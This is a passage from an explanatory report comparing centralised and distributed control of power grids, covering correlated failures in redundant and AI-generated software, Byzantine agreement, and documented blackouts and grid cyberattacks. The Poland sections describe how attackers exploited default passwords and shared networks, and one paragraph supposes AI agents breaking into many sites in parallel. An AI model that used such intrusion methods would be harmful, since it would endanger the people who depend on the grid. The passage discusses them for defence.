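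The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not apply to other problems. They also did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that groups of three programs from the experiment, deciding by majority vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups were less reliable than some single programs, so an owner could not count on that improvement for any particular group.

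### Why hard inputs defeat independent teams

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically why separate work doesn't lead to separate failures. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input *x*. If two teams work independently, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all the inputs that the programs will meet, the chance that both fail is

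E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty varies from input to input. This variance is positive unless every input is equally hard. So in any realistic case, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams work separately.

Suppose that storms make up 2% of a grid's operating conditions, and that any team's controller has a 50% chance of making a dangerous choice in a given storm but never makes one in calm weather. Each controller then fails 1 time in 100 overall. Two controllers both fail 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005 of the time, or 1 time in 200, so adding the second controller only halves the risk. If their failures were independent overall, both would fail 1 time in 10,000.

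Majority voting doesn't help in this example, because the chance that at least two of three controllers are wrong in a storm is also 50%. Voting would reduce errors in a storm only if each controller were right more than half the time. If storms were a little harder and each controller had a 60% chance of being wrong, a vote among three would be wrong 65% of the time and a vote among five 68%.

Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), offered a more hopeful result. If the teams must use different methods, A and B, an input that is hard for one may be easy for the other. The chance that both programs fail is then

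E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if different inputs tend to be hard for each. Suppose controllers built by method A fail only in storms and those built by method B fail only in heatwaves. If storms and heatwaves never coincide, a controller from A and a controller from B never fail together, whereas they sometimes would if their failures were independent.

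Showing that a real pair has this property is much harder. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system, because measuring it would take many programs written by each method. They also warned that the second method may be so much worse than the first that two programs written by the first would be safer than one written by each.

Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software versions in its A320, but Boeing decided against them for the 777 because it reasoned that they would restrict the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

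Learned controllers could make it easier to measure how often controllers fail together. An owner could train fifty controllers by each of two methods and count their shared failures in a simulator, whereas nobody could afford to hire enough teams of programmers to write that many. But the count would leave out any conditions missing from the simulator, and those are probably the ones in which every controller trained on it is weak.

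Testing the real controllers together also takes a long time. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at very high levels of reliability. If two emergency controllers each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand once in 100 million. Confirming this would take about 300 million demands without a joint failure, by the rule from the earlier section on testing. An owner who could run that many would have tested the joint failure rate directly, and so would not need to assume independence.

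Damare and colleagues paired a learned controller with a droop backup. This is one practical way to make sure controllers differ, because the droop rule has no training data and so can't have the same training gaps as the learned controller.

### Do different AI models make the same errors?

AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

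Most of the failing programs got the same two conditions wrong, both of which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

Ron and colleagues concluded that voting was still worthwhile. Single programs averaged 387 failures per million inputs, while groups of three averaged 131. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, that average would be about 173. So voting worked well against that program, but much less well against the mistake that many programs shared, because two programs with that mistake outvoted the third in their group.

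*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of 12 models on 224 programming problems. Majority votes among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. The failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is bad for safety because a backup controller matters most in extreme conditions.

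Language models also share errors when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed answers from more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies. Replacing two less accurate models with two more accurate ones would reduce errors, but a larger fraction of the remaining errors would be shared.

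As a result, a vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar overlap in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

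None of these experiments tested a controller, so their figures can't be used as β for one. Language models are trained on much the same text, which probably explains part of the overlap, but two controllers for different gas plants might have no training data in common.

Robots are a closer comparison. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) let a general-purpose AI model control a simulated robot without special training for the job. Its success rate was 46.7%. Two controllers trained on robot demonstrations had success rates of 41.4% and 49.2% on their own. When the AI model could hand over to one of these controllers, the rate rose to 53.0% with the first and 56.0% with the second. Combining different methods helped, as Littlewood and Miller's result suggests it can. But neither the AI model nor the trained controllers could reliably do high-precision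 tasks that depend on careful contact between objects, so some tasks were hard for both, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) reports that, in simulated robots, states chosen to make one learned controller fail also made separately trained controllers fail, at rates ranging from 13% to 98%.

Here too, using a different supplier or type of neural network is probably not enough to make failures independent. Grid controllers from three companies might all have trained on the same standard simulator, with similar rewards. If that simulator leaves out a certain kind of storm, none of the three will have trained for it. To claim a low β, an owner would have to trace what the controllers share, including their simulators, training data, sensors and settings, and then test them together on the hardest conditions available.

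### What if some controllers send false values?

A failed controller may stop working or make a bad choice, but it can also send false information to the others. If two controllers disagree, there may be no way to tell which is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that solves this by switching the signals to red when its two programs differ. A grid has no equivalent of a red signal, so it needs at least a third controller to break the tie.

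If every controller sends its answer to one reliable voting device, a group of three is enough to outvote one faulty member. In general, a group of 2*f* + 1 controllers can outvote *f* faulty members. But the voting device is then a new single point of failure.

Under distributed control, the controllers may have to reach agreement by sending messages to one another. This is hard because a faulty controller can tell different neighbours different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), modelled this problem as a group of generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. They proved that with ordinary messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal, so tolerating *f* traitors requires at least 3*f* + 1 generals.

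Imperial College London teaches the proof for three generals by comparing two cases, which also apply to the island grid. Suppose the wind farm's controller tells the gas plant and the battery whether to raise or lower their output, and the two then compare what they heard. Working controllers must all do the same thing, and they must obey the wind farm's controller if it is working properly.

In the first case, the battery's controller is faulty. The wind farm sends the battery and the gas plant an order to raise their output, but the battery sends the gas plant a message saying it received "lower". The gas plant must raise its output, because the wind farm is working properly.

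In the second case, the wind farm's controller is faulty. It sends "raise" to the gas plant and "lower" to the battery, and the battery correctly relays "lower" to the gas plant. The gas plant has received exactly the same messages as in the first case, so it must again raise its output. By the same reasoning, the battery must lower its output, because it received "lower" from the wind farm and "raise" from the gas plant. The two working controllers now do opposite things, so no set of rules can protect three controllers against one faulty one.

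A fourth controller solves the problem. Suppose the wind farm now sends its order to three machines, which share the orders they received and follow the majority. If the wind farm is faulty, all three machines are working, so they compare the same three reports and reach the same decision. If one of the machines is faulty, each of the other two has the true order from both the wind farm and the other working machine, and these two copies outnumber the false report.

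The same limit applies to larger groups. If 3*f* controllers could tolerate *f* faulty ones, then three computers could each simulate *f* of them and so tolerate one faulty computer, which the two cases rule out. Tolerating two faulty controllers therefore takes seven, and tolerating ten takes 31.

Digital signatures remove this limit. If the wind farm has to sign its orders and nobody can forge its signature, the battery can show the gas plant the signed order it received to lower output. The gas plant then has two contradictory orders with the same signature, which proves that the wind farm is faulty. Droop controllers avoid the problem because they exchange no messages and don't need to agree.

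All these results take the number of faulty controllers as given. A group of 31 can tolerate ten faulty members, but if all 31 run the same software, one bad update can make them all faulty. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025), which proposes this kind of voting for AI systems, therefore recommends models with different designs or training data. Controllers can also agree on a wrong value. If they all read the same stuck thermometer, they will agree that the reactor is at 80 °C while it overheats.

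## What have real failures and attacks shown about one controller and many?

Some large blackouts have started in a single control room that lost its alarms, and others in hundreds of separate devices that had the same setting. The cases below are evidence about how control is arranged, not about AI, because the equipment ran on conventional rules chosen by engineers, owners or regulators rather than on learned controllers.

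### A control room without alarms

On 14 August 2003, shortly after 2 p.m., the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working. The operators could still call up data on their screens, but they received no alarms when lines failed, and they did not know that the software had stopped. Investigators found that two parts of the program had tried to change the same data at the same moment.

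When FirstEnergy's main server failed at 2:41, its programs moved automatically to a backup server, but the alarm program was still jammed after the move. The backup server failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the servers without checking with the operators that the alarms worked. The regional coordinator was supposed to watch the same lines, but its analysis program was out of action for most of the afternoon because somebody had switched off its automatic runs for a repair and forgotten to switch them back on.

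Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, each time pushing more power onto the remaining lines. The US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout judged that the operators could still have prevented it by cutting off customers around Cleveland and Akron who were using about 1,500 megawatts, but the operators didn't know they needed to. After another major line disconnected at 4:06, the failure spread across the north-east of the continent within minutes. About 50 million people lost power, and the grid lost 61,800 megawatts of demand.

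The blackout supports the case against relying on one control centre, since FirstEnergy's silent alarms let the trouble grow. It also shows that a backup helps little if the fault carries over to it. But many local controllers, the relays on individual lines, then spread the trouble far beyond Ohio. Once some lines were heavily overloaded, relays on other lines reacted as if there were a short circuit nearby and disconnected them too.

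In response, the United States made its previously voluntary reliability standards for the grid mandatory, including rules on trimming trees and training operators.

### A limit that nobody had told the grid operator about

On 28 September 2016, a storm with tornadoes brought down transmission lines in South Australia. The resulting faults made the voltage dip six times in two minutes. Wind turbines normally stay connected through such dips, but many of those in South Australia cut their output because a protective setting allowed only a certain number of dips within two minutes.

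Nine wind farms reached their limits and together lost 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds, about a quarter of South Australia's demand. Power flowed in from neighbouring Victoria to replace it, and the line between the two states overloaded and disconnected. South Australia was then isolated with far too little generation, and about 850,000 customers lost power.

The Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the grid, didn't know about the limit, so its studies assumed the turbines would stay connected. The wind farms fixed the problem by changing the setting to allow more dips, and the operator started asking for such details.

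These wind farms had different owners and locations, so they seemed like the kind of independent units that make a grid robust. If only one had reached its limit, the line from Victoria could probably have covered the loss.

### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

Germany found a similar weakness before it caused a blackout. In the 2000s, its connection rules required inverters in small solar installations to disconnect if the grid frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. (An inverter converts direct current from solar panels into the alternating current used by the grid.) The rule made sense while there was little solar power, because a high frequency means there is too much generation.

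By about 2011, Germany had so many solar panels that if the grid's frequency had risen to 50.2 Hz on a sunny day, they could all have disconnected together, removing many thousands of megawatts. The reserve for sudden losses across the whole of continental Europe was 3,000 megawatts, so a small surplus of power could have become a severe shortage. The frequency had already passed 50.2 Hz in November 2006, when the European grid split into three parts and the north-eastern part briefly exceeded 51 Hz.

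Germany changed the rule for new inverters and made the owners of more than 300,000 existing installations adjust theirs. New inverters reduce their output as the frequency rises, by 40% for each hertz above 50.2. If 10,000 megawatts of solar power were running when the frequency reached 50.45 Hz, all of it would disconnect under the old rule. Under the new one, output would fall by 10%, or 1,000 megawatts, which would help to correct the surplus.

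The new inverters still share one setting. The danger came from every device switching off completely at the same threshold. A shared rule that makes devices respond gradually, as droop control does, can make a grid more stable.

### Data centres that leave together

In Virginia, the devices that disconnected consumed power instead of producing it. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor (a device that protects equipment from voltage surges) failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. As intended, circuit breakers disconnected the line within a fraction of a second and then reconnected it several times to test whether the fault had gone. The fault was still there, so the voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds.

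Data centres have batteries and backup generators to protect their computers from such dips. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, many also count the dips. After three within a minute, a typical data centre switches to its own power supply and stays there until someone switches it back by hand. That evening, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand disappeared at that moment, of the roughly 1,500 megawatts lost in total, and did not return for hours.

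Each data centre disconnected its own demand, and the utility's equipment disconnected none. Disconnecting was reasonable for each of them, since repeated dips may be a sign of worse to come. The rule resembles the one in South Australia eight years earlier, but this time the disconnections left the grid with too much power.

Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of data centres at 60. Its headline is more alarming than the measurements. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and the voltage at 7% above normal, and NERC considered neither dangerous. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitors that had been raising it. NERC was concerned that data centres were growing quickly and that grid planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not of large customers.

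Another 1,500 megawatts or so dropped off the grid in the same area on 17 February 2025, and about 3,800 megawatts did on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, called the 2026 event the largest of its kind in its history.

The trigger was again minor. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presents preliminary findings from PJM and the local utility, Dominion. A wire had pulled free from its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. The relays and breakers worked correctly. Even so, data centres with a combined demand of 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. With so much less power flowing through the lines, the voltage rose, and about a minute later the high voltage drove off a further 1,099 megawatts. (The two figures add up to slightly more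 than the net loss of demand.)

So this was a small cascade, in which the disconnection of some data centres led others to disconnect. The breakers' attempts to reconnect the line may also have contributed, as they did in 2024, because both waves came within seconds of an attempt. Grid frequency reached 60.092 Hz. PJM reduced generation and brought supply and demand back within its balancing limits after nine minutes. The data centres reconnected within half an hour.

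PJM was serving almost 100,000 megawatts of demand that morning, so the loss was under 4% of that, and PJM is part of the much larger eastern grid. The same loss would be far more serious in Texas, where the frequency moves about three times as far for each megawatt lost, according to the NERC figures given earlier. South Australia blacked out after losing far fewer megawatts, which made up a much larger share of its supply.

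Similar disturbances have occurred outside Virginia. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) contains a draft alert on "computational loads", meaning data centres and cryptocurrency mines. NERC had analysed many sudden losses of such demand in the eastern and Texas grids since 2022, and planning studies had not predicted them. In the draft, NERC asks grid companies to collect the protection settings of these sites, include them in simulations, and test how new sites respond to a change in voltage. Companies must report what they have done in response to an alert of this kind, but they do not have to carry out the actions.

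Two years after the first large event in Virginia, the settings were still causing problems. On 16 November 2026, PJM (2026) asked the federal energy regulator to approve ride-through requirements for computational sites of 50 megawatts or more. They would apply to new sites from January 2027, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted a separate proposal in November, following a federal order in July.

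PJM says the inverters at wind and solar plants also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and that it adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. Each new type of equipment seems to arrive with settings that protect the equipment, and grid operators discover the combined effect of those settings after a disturbance.

### The Iberian blackout

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off power to more than 50 million people. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal lost 5,900, all in about 90 seconds. The expert panel that investigated the blackout published its final report in March 2026. It found several causes, most of which concern who was controlling the voltage and how.

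In an alternating-current grid, some power, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A power plant can do either, so it can act as a local voltage controller if its owner sets it up to measure the voltage and respond.

Most Spanish renewable plants instead ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in constant proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Suppose a solar plant produces 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If it cuts its output to 50 megawatts, it absorbs only 10 units, and the voltage rises. A plant that regulated voltage would respond by absorbing more.

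In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France stopped the swings, partly by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines within Spain. But these measures also raised the voltage, because they left lines lightly loaded, and lightly loaded lines produce reactive power.

According to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which follows the panel's account, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts from 12:32, which also reduced the reactive power they absorbed. Smaller wind and solar units lost another 208 megawatts. Some rooftop solar systems switched off because of high voltage, so those homes drew more power from the grid.

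At 12:32:57, protection equipment disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. The voltage rose further. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, lists the next losses as 727 megawatts near Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts in several provinces a second later. Each disconnected plant stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at the plants still connected.

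By 12:33:19, the Iberian grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and within two seconds its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Under-frequency relays cut off customers as designed, but they were meant for a shortage of generation. They could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further.

Several other safeguards were missing or too slow:

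- Spain had devices called shunt reactors that absorb reactive power, but people had to switch them by hand. Operators had disconnected some of them during the earlier swings, when the voltage was low. At 12:32, about 58% of their capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.
- Several large conventional plants, which were required to help control voltage, met their targets for reactive power less than 75% of the time.
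- Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, while most of Europe stops at 420. Some plants only had to stay connected up to 435, so there could be no margin at all between a permitted voltage and a disconnection.
- Some plants disconnected below the voltage they were required to tolerate, or without the required delay. Digital Substation reports at least ten disconnections that broke the rules.

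Solar and wind producers denied that they had failed to help. In a joint statement carried by Strategic Energy's *ENTSO-E factual report on the Iberian blackout* (2025), three of their associations said that renewable plants "were not legally allowed to participate in voltage control". Other accounts largely support them. Gouverneur, in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, says that Spain required renewable plants to provide voltage service through a fixed power factor. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, notes that Spain had for years required plants to be able to control voltage but had not used this capability.

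The reply is convincing about how the plants ran, but it does not excuse the plants that disconnected too early. The Spanish solar association, UNEF, goes further and says the blackout would probably have been avoided if regulators had approved measures such as voltage control by renewables when the industry asked for them. UNEF has an interest in saying this, but the panel's simulations do show that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

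Spain changed its rules in June 2025. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, began authorising renewable plants for the new voltage control service, which it planned to start on 1 January 2026. The operator sends each plant a target, and the plant adjusts its reactive power to follow it. According to SMM's *'Red Eléctrica' Launches Real-Time Voltage Control for Renewables in Spain* (2026), the service has been live since 17 March, with more than 50 installations taking part and about 6,700 megawatts qualified. The panel also recommended automatic switching for the reactors and checks on generators' protection settings.

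During the Iberian blackout, the central operators had to act by hand within seconds, and most of the plants that could have acted locally had instructions not to, so the blackout is not good evidence against either central or decentralised control. The repair is a form of layered control. The blackout does show that having many owners and manufacturers does not make controllers independent, because a single national rule had given most of the renewable plants the same behaviour.

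### One valuable target or many weak doors

Attacks differ from accidents because attackers choose their targets. A central control system is worth a great deal of effort to them, since whoever takes it over can command everything connected to it.

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. After months inside the companies' office networks, they used the operators' own control systems to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also destroyed communication equipment so that the operators could not close the breakers remotely. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored the supply within about six hours. The outage would have lasted much longer if the equipment had only worked through the central computer.

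Ten years later, attackers targeted many small sites in Poland. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, they struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, two heat and power plants and a manufacturer. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to cyberattacks, calls the attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson.

At each farm, the attackers entered through the substation that connects it to the grid. These substations usually have no staff. Each had a remote-access device that could be reached from the internet and required only a password to log in. CERT Polska could not establish exactly how the attackers got in, because the attackers had wiped the devices. Some of the devices had gone for long periods with known security flaws. Companies in the industry also often reuse the same accounts and passwords at many sites. If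 that happened here, one stolen password could have given access to several farms.

Much of the equipment at the farms still had its default passwords. The attackers damaged the controllers that link the farms to the local grid companies, along with some protective relays, operators' computers and communication devices. The grid companies could no longer monitor the farms or control them remotely.

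Yet the farms kept generating because the turbines and solar panels did not need the damaged controllers to produce power. The droop controllers in the island example likewise keep working when the central computer fails. The farms were also partly lucky, because the attackers had enough access to risk interrupting generation too, according to CERT Polska. It also cites analyses showing that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped at once.

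The attackers broke into about ten times as many places as in Ukraine but cut off nobody. They were not trying to do the same thing in both countries, so how control was arranged explains only part of the difference. The estimate for the loss of all 30 farms is better evidence, but it depends on their total size and might have been different if the same password had opened 3,000 farms.

Some small differences between sites helped. Where an operator's computer had a different administrator password, the attackers tried and failed to guess it and left the computer undamaged. The different password was enough against this attack, even though devices of the same model with different passwords are not diverse in the way that separately written programs are.

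The attackers treated the larger of the two heat and power plants, which supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, as a valuable target. Intruders first entered its network in the spring, then stole passwords and studied its industrial systems over several months, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were responsible throughout. When the attackers released software to destroy the plant's data, the plant's security software detected and blocked it. Owners of unstaffed substations often don't pay for the protection and monitoring staff that a large plant can afford.

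### From a wind farm to a heating plant

The smaller heat and power plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, shows what can happen when weak sites share a network with more important ones. CERT Polska described it separately in its August 2026 *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* because the investigation took more than three months.

Early on 29 December, the plant's steam turbine and water treatment system stopped. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and the plant's staff assumed the contractors had made a mistake. The staff reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of the other attacks that day.

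The attackers had reached the heating plant from a wind farm. The local grid company used a private mobile network to communicate with equipment at many sites, including both of these. It protected its own control centre by requiring messages to and from a wind farm's controller to pass through a simple, limited kind of connection. But the network let devices at different sites connect directly to one another. From the wind farm's router, the attackers found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password, and it gave them a way into the rest of the plant.

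The attackers explored the plant's network for a week. On the day of the attack, they stopped three of the plant's programmable controllers and locked them with a password. Starting at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network, the staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. No customers lost heat or electricity.

The wind farm and the heating plant were separate on an organisation chart. They had different owners and different jobs, and neither controlled the other, but a shared network connected them. An attacker who wants to reach one important plant can try to enter through any weakly protected site on its network. If each of 30 sites independently has a 2% chance per year of letting an intruder in, the chance that at least one does is about 45%. Proper isolation would limit the loss to one small site, but without it the intruder gets within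 reach of the heating plant.

CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route, but it found that the same network configuration is common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. It recommends blocking connections between sites unless they are needed, and trusting a private network no more than the internet if the plant cannot check its configuration. Plants should also change default passwords and watch for unusual traffic. These measures keep the sites separate in practice, and they cost much less than replacing the controllers.

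### How many small devices would it take?

Thirty farms were too few to threaten the Polish grid, but household appliances number in the millions. In *BlackIoT* (2018), Soltan, Mittal and Poor of Princeton University simulated an attacker who takes over internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters and switches them on at the same time. In one simulation, on a model of the Polish grid, a 1% rise in demand overloaded lines one after another until 86% of demand had lost power. They estimated that an attacker would need about 210,000 air conditioners to cause that rise.

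That result depends on how the simulated grid responds. A year later, Huang, Cárdenas and Baldick repeated such attacks on a detailed model of a large North American grid that included the protections real grids have. In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, they found that an attack could cut off some customers or split the grid, but a complete blackout was much harder to cause. Under-frequency relays limited the damage. No attacker is known to have tried such an attack on a real grid.

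In both the simulations and the Polish attacks, having many devices protects a grid only if an attacker has to break into each one separately. If the devices share a password or a software flaw, breaking into thousands may take little more effort than breaking into one.

AI is likely to make separate break-ins easier too. The Polish attackers had already automated part of their work, but crudely. CERT Polska observed that when the attack failed on one device in a group, it did not continue to the next. An AI agent could look for another way in, and copies of it could work on many sites at once. Suppose a skilled person or an AI agent needs two days to break into each differently protected site. One person would need 60 days for thirty sites, which may be long enough for somebody to notice. Thirty agents working at the same time would need two days.

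Different passwords would still help, because a password stolen at one farm would not work at the others. But owners could no longer count on small sites being too much trouble to attack. They would need to give each substation some of the protection that saved the large heating plant, or make sure that losing many substations at once does little harm.

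## Can controllers that each work correctly make the whole system unstable?

Controllers that all follow their rules correctly can still make a grid or plant swing, drift or shut down, because each one reacts to changes that the others cause. The data centres in Virginia each protected their computers as designed, and together they left the grid with 1,500 megawatts too much power. Engineers know remedies for most of these problems, but a remedy usually works only if every controller uses it, so somebody has to set the rule for all of them.

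### Ten thousand batteries and one price

If 10,000 homes each had a 5-kilowatt battery set to start charging when the price of electricity fell below 10 cents, demand would jump by 50 megawatts when the price crossed that line. On the eastern North American grid, this would lower the frequency by only about 0.002 Hz, based on NERC's figures. A million such batteries in Texas would add 5,000 megawatts of demand. If the effect grew in proportion, the frequency there would fall by about 0.74 Hz, roughly to the level at which relays start to cut off customers.

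Devices that follow prices can also make demand swing back and forth. Suppose a town uses 40 megawatts at night and 80 in the evening, plus 50 megawatts of washing, drying and charging that homes can move between the two. At first all 50 are in the evening, which brings evening demand to 130. The devices respond to the previous day's prices, so the next day all the flexible use moves to the cheaper night period. Night demand is now 90 megawatts and evening demand is 80, so the evening is cheaper and everything moves back the day after. The peak alternates between 130 and 90 megawatts and never settles at 85, where demand in the two periods would be equal.

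If a different tenth of the homes can switch periods each day, only 5 megawatts moves at a time, and both periods reach 85 megawatts after nine days.

In *Agent-Based Control for Decentralised Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid*, Ramchurn, Vytelingum and colleagues (2011) used British electricity use as the basis for simulating 500 homes with software agents that scheduled appliances and heating to save money. With a fixed price, demand had broad plateaus in the morning and evening. With a cheap night rate, the agents created a new peak in the cheap hours. Prices that changed every half hour moved the peaks again, because a low price for the next half hour made all the homes switch on together.

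The researchers then made the agents respond more slowly. Each agent used predicted prices for the next day, moved its appliances only part of the way towards the best time, and had only a small chance each day of rescheduling its heating. In a simulation of 5,000 homes, the researchers measured the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand and is higher when the load is flatter. When 5% of the agents rescheduled their heating each day, the load factor rose from 0.6 to 0.76, about equal to the researchers' estimate for the best possible schedule. When all of them rescheduled every day, it never settled and averaged 0.55, slightly worse than at the start.

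The slow agents cut peak household demand by up to 17% without exchanging messages. The researchers' program for optimising the same task centrally ran out of memory beyond 75 homes with three movable loads each, so they extrapolated their estimate for 5,000 homes from smaller groups.

But nothing in the simulation forces a household to react slowly. Ramchurn and colleagues showed that homes with an agent save more than homes without one, but they did not compare slow-reacting agents with fast-reacting ones. A supplier whose product reacts faster might win customers and bring the peaks back.

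The electricity supplier can also help stabilise the loop. Voice, Vytelingum and colleagues (2011) proved in *Decentralised Control of Micro-Storage in the Smart Grid* that if a supplier adapts its prices in a particular way, home batteries controlled only to save their owners money settle into an efficient pattern. A random delay is a simpler remedy for sudden steps. If each of the 10,000 batteries waits a random time of up to ten minutes before it starts, the 50-megawatt jump becomes a rise of about 5 megawatts per minute, which other plants can follow.

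### Errors that grow along a chain

In some plants, each stage feeds the next. Picture a row of 100 tanks, each draining into the one after it, with a controller on each tank that adjusts the outflow to keep the level steady. If every controller passes on variations in flow slightly enlarged, by 5%, a variation of 1 litre per minute at the first tank grows to

1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 130 litres per minute

at the last. Engineers call this string instability, and they have studied it mostly in lines of automated vehicles, where a light touch of the brakes at the front can become an emergency stop at the back. A short test would probably miss it, because after ten tanks the variation is only 1.6 times its original size. If each controller instead shrank the variation by 5%, less than 1% of it would reach the end of the row. The remedy is therefore to design every controller so that it passes on less than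 it receives, or to give all of them direct information about what is happening at the front.

In *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks* (2011), Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues studied large networks in which small random disturbances affect every unit and each controller can only compare itself with its neighbours. They proved that such controllers cannot keep a long row coordinated as a whole, even if no single disturbance grows as it travels.

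For example, consider a row of batteries in which each one adjusts its charge towards that of its neighbours. Suppose neighbouring batteries typically differ by 1 percentage point. If these differences are independent, their variances add along the row, so the typical difference between the two ends grows with the square root of the number of batteries. The ends typically differ by about 10 points in a row of 100 batteries, and by about 50 in a row of 2,500. One end could be nearly empty and the other nearly full, even though every battery closely matches its neighbours.

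How fast the variance grows depends heavily on the shape of the network. In a flat mesh, many paths connect any two units and hold them together, so the variance grows only with the logarithm of the number of units. In a three-dimensional lattice, it stops growing. The variance grows faster for vehicles, which have momentum. If they measure only their distance and speed relative to their neighbours, the variance in a single row grows with the cube of the number of vehicles.

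Better tuning does not remove this limit. Bamieh and colleagues showed that it holds for a class of linear controllers that use only local comparisons, unless their corrections can become stronger without bound as the network grows. The errors no longer accumulate if each battery also has an absolute measurement, such as how far its own charge is from a target of 60%.

The mathematics is based on identical units in a regular pattern, which real grids don't have. The slow drift also isn't always dangerous. The researchers say that in a line of vehicles, it reduces how much traffic a road can carry but doesn't cause collisions, because each vehicle still keeps its distance from the next.

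### When no controller has all the information

In 1968 the mathematician Hans Witsenhausen published a small problem, now known as Witsenhausen's counterexample, that shows how hard it is to design two controllers separately. A quantity starts at a random distance *x* from zero, and two controllers act on it in turn. The first one measures *x* exactly, but has to pay for any correction *u*₁. The second can correct for free, but has only a noisy reading of the result. With numbers that researchers often use for this problem, the total cost is the average of

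0.04 *u*₁² + (*x* + *u*₁ − *u*₂)²

where *u*₂ is the second controller's correction, *x* has a standard deviation of 5, and the noise in the second reading has a standard deviation of 1.

In the obvious design, the first controller does nothing and the second removes its best estimate of the deviation. The noise leaves an average squared error of 25/26, so the cost is about 0.96. Small changes to this design hardly lower the cost. If both controllers use linear rules, with each correction proportional to the reading, the lowest possible cost is still about 0.96.

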